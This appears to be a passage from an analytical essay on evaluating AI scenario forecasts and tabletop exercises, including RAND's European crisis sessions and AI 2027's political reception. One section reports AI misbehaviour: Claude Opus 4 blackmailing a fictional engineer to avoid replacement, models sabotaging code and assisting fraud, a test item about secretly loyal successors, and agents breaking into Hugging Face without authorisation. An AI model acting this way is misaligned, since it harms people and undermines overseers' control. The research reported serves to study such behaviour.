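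Chermack and colleagues also describe a case that would have counted as a failure in 2006 but a success later. In 2005 the new director of NASA's Johnson Space Center asked for a 20-year strategy. A team wrote three scenarios, including one in which the centre linked NASA, private companies and other countries. At a retreat in 2006, the centre's leaders rejected the scenarios, and many of them considered commercial human spaceflight unrealistic. The centre later formed alliances with industry and appointed a chief technologist, and its staff began using terms from the scenarios.

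The shared vocabulary suggests the exercise had some influence. But private spaceflight grew quickly in those years, and the centre would probably have had to work with companies like SpaceX anyway. One of the two researchers who studied the case had also worked inside NASA for more than three decades. That gave them access to discussions outsiders never see, but made it harder to judge the centre impartially.

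### What anyone has measured in AI exercises

There is much less evidence on whether exercises about advanced AI improve decisions. The most likely source is Intelligence Rising, the game about an AI race. In October 2024 its facilitators announced a separate paper that would evaluate the game's effect on participants. That evaluation was still forthcoming when Gruetzemacher and colleagues published the journal version of their own paper in February 2025, and it doesn't appear to have come out since.

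The organisers seem to have data. *Intelligence Rising*, a page from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, describes surveys before and after play, observation during the game and assessments by the facilitator. The organisers promise publications "shortly", and the delay may have an ordinary explanation, such as slow peer review. Until the results are published, the game's 43 sessions, which some people cite as evidence of its value, show only how often it has been played.

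Even if the evaluation appears, it might not do much to settle whether the game improves decisions. The first purpose CSER lists for the game is to make radically transformative AI and its risks feel more plausible. If players find the risks more plausible afterwards, the game has worked as intended, but that change in belief could lead to better or worse decisions, depending on how large the risks are and what the players do about them.

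The facilitators report that players were often more engaged and creative in person than online, where email distracted them. Twenty-two of the games were paid workshops, so some organisations considered the game worth buying. These are signs that people like the exercise. The best-documented change of mind is that of the facilitators, who became much more worried that an AI race could lead to war.

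Organisers of scenario exercises could easily collect better data on participants' beliefs, as a survey at a public talk shows. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, gave people the same questionnaire before and after an event at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. They matched the before and after answers of 89 people on how likely AI is to cause human extinction or severe disempowerment, how confident they were and how high a priority the problem should be. The event was a talk with a discussion, not an exercise, and there was no comparison group. Still, organisers who have held dozens of sessions could use the same method to collect many more matched answers.

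RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises already end with players reconsidering their first advice. If each player wrote down a recommendation at the start and another at the end, RAND could report how many changed their minds and in which direction. RAND would then be measuring an effect of the exercises rather than only counting sessions, though it still couldn't tell whether the new advice was better.

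Evidence about real policies is just as thin. There is no well-documented case from 2025 or 2026 of a government adopting an AI policy because of an exercise. Officials do report testing policies against scenarios, and the AI Futures Project reports that its own priorities changed while it was writing one. To trace a policy to an exercise, someone would need a record of what officials intended beforehand, a change soon afterwards and documents linking the change to the exercise. Much of this material is probably confidential, so there may be cases that nobody outside government knows about.

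### A trial that could answer the question

Organisers could use a randomised trial to find out whether an exercise improves decisions. They would invite officials and company staff who work on AI, and randomly assign each person to the exercise or to a briefing on the same facts. The briefing should last as long as the exercise and include a group discussion. Otherwise the exercise participants might make better decisions only because they had more time to talk.

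A week later, everyone would work alone on the same new problem. For example, a company might report that one of its AI agents may have copied itself to servers abroad, and participants would have 45 minutes to write a memo recommending what to do in the first 24 hours. The problem should differ from the exercise, or players could repeat what they had heard there. The organisers could also plant a false report among the documents, so that judges can check who noticed it.

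Experts would write the scoring rules before the trial, and two judges would mark each memo without knowing which group its writer was in. Before the judging, someone would have to remove remarks that could identify the writer's group, such as "as we saw in the exercise". If the two judges often disagreed about the same memo, the scores would be weak evidence about either group.

Participants should also get a second problem in which the right answer is to stay calm, such as a faulty software update that looks like an attack. The invented figures below show why.

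| | Shut systems down during a real attack | Shut systems down after a faulty update |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise group | 80% | 60% |
| Briefing group | 60% | 20% |

If the test had included only the first problem, the exercise would seem to have worked. Across both problems, the exercise group makes the right choice 60% of the time and the briefing group 70%, so the exercise has mostly taught people to be alarmed. The exercise group might still be the better one to have in charge if missing a real attack does far more harm than a needless shutdown. The organisers should therefore decide how much weight to give each error before they see the results.

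The trial would have to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² people in each group

This assumes the participants are independent, but people in the same session influence one another. With *m* people per session and a correlation of *ρ* between their scores, researchers must multiply the required number of participants by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. For sessions of 12 and a correlation of 0.1, that factor is 2.1.

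| Difference to detect | People per group if independent | People per group in sessions of 12 | Sessions per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 63 | 132 | 11 |
| 0.3 standard deviations | 175 | 367 | 31 |
| 0.2 standard deviations | 393 | 825 | 69 |

A trial that could detect the largest of these differences would need 22 sessions and 264 people. RAND held ten sessions with 119 people for its Viral Uplift scenario alone, so a large organiser could run such a trial. Detecting a small effect would take 138 sessions, which is probably too many. If a 22-session trial found no difference, it would therefore rule out a large benefit but not a modest one.

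After six months, the organisers would give both groups another decision problem to see whether any advantage had lasted. They would also ask what participants had changed at work, such as an emergency contact list, a response plan or a budget. People who enjoyed the exercise may want to give it credit for changes, so the organisers should ask for dated documents that show them. They should count everyone originally assigned to either group, including people who don't reply, because those who learned nothing are probably the least likely to answer.

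Busy officials may not want to risk getting the briefing, so the organisers could promise them a place in the exercise after the six months.

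## How a scenario can change the future it describes

An exercise that leads to better decisions can make its own scenario look wrong. Suppose officials play out an AI-assisted attack on city water systems, fix the weaknesses they find, and no attack succeeds. Someone who checks five years later will find that the scenario never came true. A forecast can also help bring about what it describes. If a widely read report predicts an AI race with China and the US speeds up in response, China may speed up too, and the report will look accurate.

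A forecast is self-defeating if people's reaction makes the predicted event less likely, and self-fulfilling if their reaction makes it more likely. The table shows why you can't identify either kind from the outcome alone.

| Forecast | What would have happened without it | What people did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on water systems | An attack | Fixed the systems | No attack |
| Attack on water systems | No attack | Fixed the systems | No attack |
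| AI race with China | A race | Sped up AI development | A race |
| AI race with China | No race | Sped up AI development | A race |

A warning about water systems that prevented an attack leaves the same record as a false alarm, because in both cases there was a warning and no attack. Similarly, a forecast that helped to cause a race leaves the same record as one that correctly predicted a race without influencing it.

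When a scenario can change the future it describes, each way of judging exercises runs into a problem. Someone who scores accuracy will mark a warning that helped prevent a disaster as a miss, and someone who counts false alarms will include it in the count. Someone who values learning may praise a session for changing officials' minds, even if that change started a race.

When people respond well to a warning, the absence of a disaster is almost no evidence against the warning. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a danger is real. If it is real, it has an 80% chance of causing a disaster when nobody acts and a 10% chance when people prepare. If nobody acts and nothing happens, the official should lower the 50% estimate to 17%. If people prepare and nothing happens, the official should lower it only to 47%.

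Rewarding forecasters for accuracy can favour weaker warnings. Suppose a disaster has a 60% chance of happening if nobody publishes a forecast, and every 10 points of published probability prompt enough preparation to lower the real chance by five points. Publishing 60% would lower the real chance to 30%, so the forecast would look alarmist. Publishing 40% would lower it only to 40%, so the forecast would be accurate, but the disaster would be more likely.

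### How Moore's law became a target

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who went on to co-found the chipmaker Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. He later revised his estimate to every two years. The US Semiconductor Industry Association then used the trend as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, which helped companies, investors and governments coordinate research and investment.

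Sarma and colleagues quote Moore, who in 1996 called the trend "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" because everyone in the industry knew that companies that didn't keep up would fall behind. A maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, for example, could prepare for the next generation of chips years ahead because it expected its customers to do the same.

Moore's law was a very good forecast, partly because chip companies worked to meet it. Nobody can say how much their efforts contributed, because there was no second chip industry without the target to compare with. The target couldn't have worked if engineers had run into a physical limit in the 1970s.

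AI forecasts could have a similar effect on spending. A company that expects a rival to automate coding in 2027 has a reason to buy more chips now. But chipmakers had a specific quantity to increase and a fairly good idea of how to do it, while nobody knows exactly which steps would lead to superintelligence. A forecast of superintelligence is therefore more likely to bring about the investment it predicts than superintelligence itself.

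Sarma and colleagues point out that shared expectations can also help, for example, to coordinate safety research and regulation. But forecasters and AI companies belong to some of the same social networks, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. A company's plans may match a forecast only because its managers know the forecasters.

### What is known about AI 2027's effect on politics

The best-known reader of AI 2027 is probably JD Vance, the US vice president. Douthat (2025) interviewed Kokotajlo about his forecast in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, a New York Times podcast episode dated 15 May 2025. Vance then appeared on the same podcast, in an episode that RealClearReligion (2025) listed on 21 May, and told Douthat that he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on". He didn't name the paper, but he almost certainly meant AI 2027.

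Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He worried that China might carry on during an American pause, and that Americans could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

Some people saw this as a success for the scenario. American officials had treated China as a rival for more than a decade, so it was encouraging that the vice president didn't dismiss a pause and seemed to understand the fear of losing control. Others thought the scenario had failed. One critic argued that its thriller plot about Chinese competition overwhelms its safety message and leaves politicians wanting to win the race. The scenario's writers had said in a footnote that they weren't trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and hoped the events would not happen, but they couldn't control what readers took from the story.

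The interview is weak evidence for either reading. Douthat brought up a pause first, so Vance's answer doesn't show that AI 2027 had made him consider one. Vance's concern about China was already common in Washington, so it may not have come from the scenario. His words are good evidence that he read AI 2027, but no public document shows that it changed his mind or any policy.

### The essay that unsettled the stock market

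Effects on share prices are easier to measure. On Sunday, 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", an essay written with Alap Shah. It is written as a market report from June 2028, in which AI has replaced so many office workers that US unemployment has reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% from its October 2026 peak. The authors called it a scenario, not a prediction.

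On Monday the S&P 500 fell 1% and the Dow Jones 1.7%, according to City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off*. Shares in several companies that the essay mentioned fell sharply, and payment firms such as Visa and Mastercard also lost value. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this may have been the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

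The essay was one of several possible causes. On the same Monday, Anthropic published an AI tool for COBOL, an old programming language that many banks still use. Shares in IBM, which sells computers and services to those banks, fell 13.2%, their biggest one-day fall since 2000. IBM is one of the 30 companies in the Dow, so its fall accounts for some of the drop in that index. Investors were also worried about new US tariffs. Reuters' *Skittish investors spooked as dystopian AI outlooks go viral* (2026) reported that US software shares had lost 24% since the start of the year, far more than one day's trading could explain.

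An analyst could better estimate the essay's effect on share prices by comparing companies it named with similar ones it left out. If shares in the named companies fell 6% and the others fell 4%, the essay might explain two percentage points of the fall. The comparison is more reliable if both groups reacted similarly to earlier AI news, because the essay may have named companies that investors were already worried about. It would still miss any effect the essay had on the whole market.

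Other people also responded to the essay, which makes its effect still harder to isolate. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a rebuttal, published within days, in which the trading firm argued that the essay showed ignorance of basic macroeconomics. Earlier that month, an essay by the AI executive Matt Shumer had urged office workers to be afraid. It received 85 million views on X, according to Fortune (2026), but view counts don't measure what readers did in response.

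A scenario can move share prices without bringing about the events it describes. Citrini's essay describes mass layoffs and loan defaults, which a 1% fall in the market doesn't cause. A long fall might push some companies to cut staff. But a scare could also lead banks to check their loans to software companies sooner, which would make defaults less likely. The same essay could have both self-fulfilling and self-defeating effects.

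### Whether stories about dangerous AI affect AI systems

Scenarios might also influence the AI systems they describe. Language models learn from text that includes descriptions of AI systems deceiving people or seizing power. Some researchers worry that a model acting as an AI assistant will imitate the AIs in that text.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this worry. They trained versions of a language model on different text during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. One version learned from ordinary web text and another from web text without most of the material about AI. Two more learned from ordinary web text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced important decisions. The AI systems behaved badly in the documents for one version and well in those for the other.

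The researchers then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in 4,174 situations. In one, based on a passage in AI 2027, the model chooses whether to make its successor loyal to its developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The invented documents covered situations similar to 2,671 of these. The researchers used the other 1,503 to test whether any effect extended to new situations.

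| Pretraining text | Bad choices in situations the documents covered | Bad choices in other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary text about AI seems to have made the model behave worse. But the filter removed general discussion of AI as well as sinister stories, so the result doesn't show how much of the harm came from the stories. Adding documents about badly behaved AI had a small effect on the model's behaviour in similar situations and none in others. A model that guessed would choose badly half the time, so a 51% rate of bad choices doesn't show a preference for bad behaviour.

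All the versions then went through the same post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave safely. The version trained on text about well-behaved AI kept its advantage. When the researchers also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, that version chose badly 9% of the time, while the version trained on ordinary text still did so 34% of the time.

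Surprisingly, the version trained on text about badly behaved AI did better after post-training than the version trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in later training. But when they added such documents only near the end of pretraining, some of the harm remained after post-training.

The models were far smaller than the leading commercial models, with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Their post-training was also simpler, and in the tests they chose between two written options rather than acting in the world.

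A single scenario is unlikely to have much effect on its own. The researchers added about 5 billion tokens, or fragments of words, to the main stage of pretraining. A scenario of 50,000 tokens would have to appear 100,000 times to match that. Even the late additions, about 500 million tokens, equal 10,000 copies. But scenarios also inspire summaries, arguments and fiction, which together could have a larger effect.

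In tests before its release in 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being replaced. Euronews (2026) reported that Anthropic now believes the behaviour originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil.

The research supports a more cautious version of this claim. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) blame Claude's blackmail in a test on a gap in its safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of chats, but in the test Claude was using tools on its own. They think it therefore fell back on expectations from pretraining, most likely picked up from science fiction. In a related test, Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

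The researchers also trained a model on documents about how Claude should behave and on stories about admirable AI systems. This reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and in a separate experiment the benefits of similar documents lasted through later training. But good examples might reduce blackmail whatever its cause, so the reduction doesn't prove that sinister stories caused it.

Later training can remove most of the behaviour, but the type of training matters. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, a shorter account of the same research, reports that the company's usual safety training made only a slight difference to a smaller model. Training on chats in which Claude advised users about ethical dilemmas reduced misbehaviour in three tests from 22% to about 1%. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models can adopt different values after identical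 later training if they were first trained on different documents about intended behaviour.

Good results on the blackmail test don't mean the wider problem is solved. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models sabotaging code and assisting fraud, and this behavior may have nothing to do with fiction.

These experiments give authors little reason to stop publishing warnings. AI companies choose their training text, so they can leave a scenario out or add better examples. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, adding good examples helped more than removing text about AI. If an author is afraid to publish a warning, officials never see it and have no similar remedy.

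### How to judge a scenario that people acted on

Authors can make it easier to account for a scenario's effect on the future by stating what they expect if nobody responds to it. For example, they might give a 30% chance that an AI-assisted attack will cut off a city's water by the end of 2028 if water companies leave their systems as they are, and a 5% chance if the companies fix the known weaknesses. If the authors think the companies are as likely to act as not, their overall forecast is 17.5%, which doesn't show how much the fixes would help.

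If all the companies fix their systems, nobody can score the 30% forecast directly, but a grader can look for failed attacks. If attackers used AI to try the old weaknesses 40 times and the repairs stopped them, the warning was probably right. If nobody tried, the warning looks more like a false alarm, although the repairs may have deterred attackers.

When only some companies act on a warning, a grader can compare them with the rest. Suppose attackers break into two of the 100 companies that fixed their systems and 12 of the 100 that didn't. The repairs may have helped, but the companies that made them may also have been more careful to begin with. The grader should therefore compare companies whose security records were similar before the warning.

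Records of earlier plans can limit how much credit a scenario gets. If an agency had already planned to spend $5 million on water security and later spends $7 million, the scenario can account for at most the extra $2 million. Authors should also write down which reactions they want and which they fear, so that readers can check for both. AI 2027, for example, could have listed more safety research as a desired reaction and a faster race with China as a feared one.

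Dated documents help show whether a scenario influenced a decision, as they do for exercises, because an official may cite a scenario to justify a decision made months earlier. If a draft of the policy is older than the scenario, the scenario probably didn't prompt the policy, unless officials had seen an early version. Interviewers should ask what led to the decision before they mention the scenario, to see whether anyone brings it up. They should also talk to opponents of the decision, who have less reason to flatter the scenario's authors.

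In Vance's case, memos from before and after April 2025 would be more informative than another interview. If officials newly proposed working with China to prevent loss of control and cited AI 2027 as a reason, that would suggest they had heeded its warning. If they instead cited it to justify spending more on beating China, that would support the critics.

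## How to assess an exercise before its outcome is known

A government department deciding this year whether to pay for another exercise can't delay until it knows whether the crisis will happen. Its staff can still examine how well the scenario is built, whether any probabilities attached to it make sense, and what the organisers have done to check whether the exercise works.

### Grading the scenario

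In *The Scenario Quality Assessment Method*, Curnin, Brooks and Brooks (2025) offer a way to grade scenarios for crisis management. Their criteria come from research on futures and foresight and cover creativity as well as critical thinking. They tested with scholars and practitioners whether different people would give similar grades, but the abstract gives no figure for how closely the raters agreed.

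Such a figure matters because raters can agree by luck. If two people each call 70 of 100 scenarios good, they will agree on about 58 of them even if they choose at random. Researchers often correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means the raters agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. If the two raters agreed on 80 of the 100 scenarios, and chance alone would produce 58% agreement, kappa would be (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. But if each had called 90 scenarios good, chance alone would produce 82% agreement, so agreeing on 80 would give a kappa slightly below 0.

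People who grade AI scenarios will probably find it easier to agree that plausibility matters than to agree on what separates a score of 3 from a 4. Experts showed a similar pattern in *Development of a Simulation Scenario Evaluation Tool*, a study from medical training, when they judged a proposed form for grading written training scenarios. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.44 to 1.0 on whether to include the form's six components, but only from 0 to 0.49 on the scales and the descriptions of each score. After the researchers revised the form, the experts agreed on all but one item.

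Lists of criteria for judging scenarios overlap a good deal. RIVM, the Dutch national institute for public health and the environment, asks for plausible, internally consistent scenarios that contrast with one another and suit the needs of decision-makers. Other researchers add completeness, and transparency about how the conclusions were reached.

Some of these standards are much easier to meet than others. *Scenario generation and scenario quality using the cone of plausibility* (2022) describes a test in which participants wrote three scenarios on average, typically a baseline, a best case and a worst case. The scenarios were more likely to do well on coherence than on any other criterion, so coherence alone is weak evidence that a scenario is good. Scenarios written first were also more likely to do well on two other criteria, including how well they fitted the context. The catastrophe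 scenario is the one an organisation needs most, so always writing it last may make it weaker.

Graders can measure some criteria. *Quality Key Figures for Developing Future Scenarios* proposes measures of consistency and of how much scenarios differ, and reports a trial of them with the managing directors of an engineering company. A simple measure of difference is the share of parameters on which two scenarios differ. If two AI scenarios differ on only one of nine yes-or-no questions, the share is 11%, and a planner may not need both.

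*The value of mass-produced COVID-19 scenarios* (Crawford and Wright, 2022) evaluated 213 scenarios from the first wave of the pandemic and found that most of the reported methods for building them were towards the lower end of the quality range. Some authors may have worked more carefully than they reported, but a reader who can't see how someone built a scenario has little reason to trust it.

### A good scenario that misses the danger

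Suppose that in early 2026 a health ministry wanted to protect hospitals from AI-assisted cyberattacks, and its analysts wrote three scenarios. In one, criminals use a commercial chatbot to write ransomware. In another, a foreign intelligence service steals a powerful model. In the third, activists download an open model and use it to attack hospitals they object to.

| Criterion | How the set meets it |
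|---|---|
| Plausibility | Each attacker has a motive and a way to get the model |
| Internal consistency | Nobody uses a tool that doesn't exist in that story |
| Difference | The attackers, models and aims all differ |
| Relevance to a decision | Each story favours a different use of the security budget |
| Transparency | The analysts list their assumptions and sources |

A grader could give this set full marks even though in all three stories a person decides to attack a hospital. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so without authorisation, during a company's test. If agents got into a hospital's systems the same way, the ministry might spend the first day waiting for a ransom demand.

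A transparent exercise can still rest on unnoticed assumptions, because analysts can list only the assumptions they know they are making. Agreement between graders doesn't rule this out, since two graders who overlook the same possibility will give the same high score. It may help to ask an outsider to write down everything the scenarios have in common, and then to write another scenario in which one of those things is false.

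The plausibility criterion can make matters worse if graders reject whatever seems strange to them. *Adapting scenario planning to create an expectation for surprises* (2025) proposes a change to a common scenario method so that risk assessors look beyond what seems probable or plausible. According to the paper, the change worked in a controlled experiment. That is encouraging, but people who expect surprises may still miss the one that happens.

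### Separating the story from its probability

A grade for quality leaves out how likely a disaster is and how much damage it would do. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one group write stories about AI disasters and another estimate their likelihood and damage. The idea came from a US terrorism insurance programme that asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, with the wind blowing from the south-west.

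Their procedure has six steps:

1. An agency, which could be a public body, a charity or an insurer, writes a detailed story about an AI catastrophe.
2. Underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers, estimate how likely it is over a given period and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, they watch for real events and update their estimates of those.
4. The agency combines the figures into an overall estimate of the risk.
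5. It publishes the story and the estimate.
6. It writes a new story and repeats the process.

Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those that nobody has thought of. Each new story moves one from the last group into the second. An analyst who relies on past events will miss most of the imagined ones, and the formal argument calculates how much this matters. For each danger, the analyst's estimate of the expected annual loss falls short by an average of

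(1 − *π*) × *λ* × *ξ*

where *π* is the chance that the analyst thinks of the danger anyway, *λ* is how often the underwriters expect it to happen each year, and *ξ* is the average loss when it does. The total shortfall is the sum over all the dangers.

Suppose the underwriters expect an AI-assisted attack on the power grid once every 100 years, and expect each attack to cost $50 billion. The expected loss is $500 million a year. An analyst with a 30% chance of thinking of the attack would include an average of $150 million a year for it, which is $350 million too little.

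However, this assumes the underwriters' estimate is correct. If such an attack happens only once every 1,000 years, the expected loss is $50 million, so the underwriters' figure is $450 million too high, while the analyst's average is only $100 million too high. The formula measures how much an analyst leaves out by not speculating, but not whether speculating makes the total more accurate.

Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that, without a real catastrophe, "there is no reality check" on the underwriters' loss estimates. They assume that errors in the estimates average out to zero. That is reasonable if some underwriters guess too high and others too low for unrelated reasons. But if they have all read the same alarming report, or all assume that a developer will shut its model down within an hour, asking more underwriters won't remove the error.

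Carpenter and colleagues make a more persuasive case for separating writers from underwriters. Someone who has spent weeks on a story about a pandemic may come to find it likely, while an underwriter who didn't write it can more easily give it a very low probability. Carpenter and colleagues also consider that underwriters may be too anxious, in which case an analyst who had never heard the story might make the better estimate. So the separation helps only if underwriters are harder to frighten than writers, which researchers could test by having both estimate the same risks.

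Under the proposal, writers should also include a point at which somebody could have prevented the disaster. In a story about a terrorist who uses a model to plan an attack, for example, a suspicious request to the model could prompt security agencies to check laboratories. Including such a point is useful however likely the scenario is, because a company can check today whether anyone would notice such a request.

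Nobody has tested the method empirically yet, and Carpenter and colleagues say the best way to find out whether it has value is to try it. The terrorism programme shows that insurers can work with invented disasters, but it is only a partial precedent because insurers in the Atlanta example are asked to estimate losses, not a probability. They also know which buildings and workers they cover near that corner, and nobody has a comparable list for an AI system that spreads across the internet.

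### Checking estimates without past losses

An underwriter who takes the Atlanta story literally should give it a probability close to zero, because a bomb is very unlikely to explode at that corner on that date. The agency therefore has to say which wider class of events the story represents, such as any deliberate release of radioactive material in a US city. Otherwise two underwriters' estimates could differ by a factor of 1,000 only because they answered different questions.

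Once the class of events is clear, the agency can check each person's estimates for contradictions. It might ask for the probability of an AI-assisted attack on hospitals one week, and of an AI-assisted attack on any essential service a few weeks later. Anyone who gives the wider class a lower probability has made a mistake, because it includes the attacks on hospitals.

Estimates of damage are easier to check than estimates of frequency. The agency could take a real cyberattack that the underwriters are unlikely to know, change the names and dates, ask them to estimate the damage, and compare their estimates with the actual cost. This would show whether they can estimate damage from a story, at least for attacks of a familiar size.

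If the event in one scenario doesn't happen within a decade, we learn little about how frequent such events are. We learn more from a large collection of scenarios. The table shows what would happen with 50 independent dangers over ten years.

| Yearly chance of each danger | Events expected in ten years | Chance that none happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 0.01% | 0.05 | 95% |

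If the underwriters had given each of the 50 dangers a 1% chance a year and none happened in ten years, their estimates would almost certainly be too high overall. If they had given each a 0.1% chance a year, they should expect ten years without any of them. This check is weaker if all the dangers require the same thing, such as AI agents that can work unsupervised for weeks, because they could then all fail to happen for the same reason.

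The agency's work is even harder to check if it is secret. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some speculation private because a misaligned AI system could learn what people are prepared for and do something else. That conflicts with publishing every story and estimate. The agency could give its private estimates to an independent auditor before anyone knows the outcome, so that at least one outsider could grade them.

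### RAND's exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France

A scenario can be plausible and be assigned a sensible probability, yet still be useless to the officials who play it. Judging an exercise therefore also requires evidence about its effects. *Designing solutions for uncertain futures* similarly distinguishes a scenario's quality from its effects on practitioners and on the wider system.

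*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on three sessions that make a good test case. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played Cabinet members during a cybersecurity crisis.

In the scenario, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional model that the government has publicly backed and funded, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. If the players act against the developer, they have to admit a failure and damage a company the country is counting on. In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable open-weight model, which anyone can download and which has few safeguards, so the players' influence over FlowGPT's developer is then of little use.

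Shamir and colleagues write that six issues dominated the discussion, though their summary lists seven. The issues include when a series of attacks becomes a national crisis and how widely to share intelligence with other countries. The officials' priorities for preparation were:

- thresholds, agreed in advance, for when an AI incident becomes a national crisis
- reviews of how exposed government systems and critical infrastructure are to AI-enabled attacks
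- technical staff who can evaluate models without relying on the developer
- specific advice for the people and organisations most at risk
- international arrangements that can start working quickly
- a regular flow of information from developers to government

These recommendations are sensible, and some came from problems during play. For example, players spent time debating whether they were in a crisis when they could have been responding to it.

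### Six steps for assessing an exercise

Organisers can make an exercise much easier to judge by doing six things, most of them before it starts:

1. State its purpose.
2. Name the decision it should inform and the person who will make that decision.
3. Record claims and indicators, with dates for checking them.
4. Appoint graders who didn't write or run the exercise.
5. Choose a comparison, such as a briefing or a plain forecast.
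6. Name the result that would count as failure.

The European exercises were meant to help senior officials engage practically with emerging AI risks. That is a fair aim, but officials achieve it just by taking part. An aim such as "find weaknesses in national crisis plans that officials didn't know about" would be easier to judge because a session could fail to achieve it.

The players were senior policymakers in three governments, so the intended users are clear enough, but the decisions the exercise was meant to inform are less clear. The summary suggests that governments could use public funding and procurement as leverage to get more information from developers. This could inform a decision such as whether the next government contract with an AI company should require it to report misuse. But a developer that doesn't want public money can ignore such conditions, and the second turn showed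 that a model from another company can quickly make them less useful. Stronger infrastructure would help in both turns. The organisers could tell each government which priorities still made sense after the second turn, since those are safer to fund.

Several of the priorities would be easy to turn into checkable claims. The examples in the table are invented, but the organisers could write similar ones with each government.

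| Priority | Claim to record | When to check |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | The government has no written rule for when an AI incident becomes a national crisis | Immediately |
| Cyberdefence reviews | No agency has assessed how exposed hospitals are to AI-enabled attacks | Immediately |
| Independent evaluation | In its next serious AI-enabled attack, the government will have only the developer's account of what the model can do | After the attack, or at the end of 2028 if none has happened |
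| International arrangements | Allies will take more than a week to agree on a joint response | After the same attack |

Recording claims would also show which findings are about the real world. Shamir and colleagues write that national agencies lacked a baseline assessment of how exposed their systems were. This is an important discovery if it is true of the real agencies, but not if it only follows from how someone wrote the scenario.

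The RAND report came out on 1 July 2026, less than two weeks before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Readers could count the breach as a success for the exercise, because AI carried out a serious cyberattack, or as a miss, because no criminals were involved. A claim recorded in advance would have shown which reading was right, or that the exercise made no prediction about such a case.

RAND's research reports go through peer review, which can catch weak reasoning but isn't meant to show whether a government later needed what the players asked for. Shamir designs and runs exercises for senior policymakers as part of his job, according to RAND's profile of him, and the UK AI Security Institute evaluates AI models itself. It would be natural for him to favor exercises and for the institute to favor independent evaluation. They may be right, but someone with no stake in either should grade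 the claims.

The discussions were similar in the German, Dutch and French sessions, which suggests that the results don't depend on one group of players. But all three groups faced the same crisis, so the scenario could have led them to the same priorities.

A better comparison would be easy to run, because the organisers built the exercises on the 2026 International AI Safety Report. They could give similar officials a two-hour briefing on that report, ask them for their priorities, and have a grader compare the lists without knowing which group wrote which. If the briefing group came up with the same six priorities, that would suggest the exercise wasn't needed to find them, though it might still have made them more memorable. Measuring whether players make better decisions would take a randomised trial. For a scenario forecast, the natural comparison is a set of plain probabilities from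 forecasters who haven't read the scenario.

The exercise could count as a failure if, by July 2027, none of the three governments has started work on a priority it hadn't already planned to address. This could be a demanding standard. If each government independently had a 10% chance of starting such work, the chance that at least one would do so would be only about 27%. The organisers would also have to arrange the follow-up in advance, while they have the officials' attention and can ask for access to dated documents.

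Shamir and colleagues don't say in their summary whether they recorded predictions, used a comparison group or planned a follow-up, but they may have done so. They may, for instance, have given each government a confidential list of weaknesses, which it would have good reasons not to publish. A fair grader should mark each step as "shown", "not shown" or "not done", and use "not done" only after asking the organisers. The summary alone shows the purpose and the users, partly shows the comparison, and does not show the rest. A department considering paying for more sessions can ask for the missing evidence before it signs the contract.

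### Whether scoring would make exercises timid

Organisers could reasonably object that grades would discourage them from taking risks. If a strange scenario might count as a failure, they could choose a familiar one, such as another ransomware attack, and find problems that everyone already knows about. Officials might also hold back if they expected their comments to be graded, and an exercise is one of the few places where a minister can safely try out a bad idea.

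An exploratory exercise is supposed to produce ideas, so it needs its own standard. Its grader should ask whether it turned up something new that someone could confirm afterwards. The scenario's probability hardly matters, and realism alone doesn't make the exercise a success. A story about rogue robots would succeed if it led one agency to discover that its emergency phone line runs through the network it is supposed to back up. This standard gives organisers a reason to try adventurous scenarios. Graders also don't need to know who said what, so officials can still speak freely.

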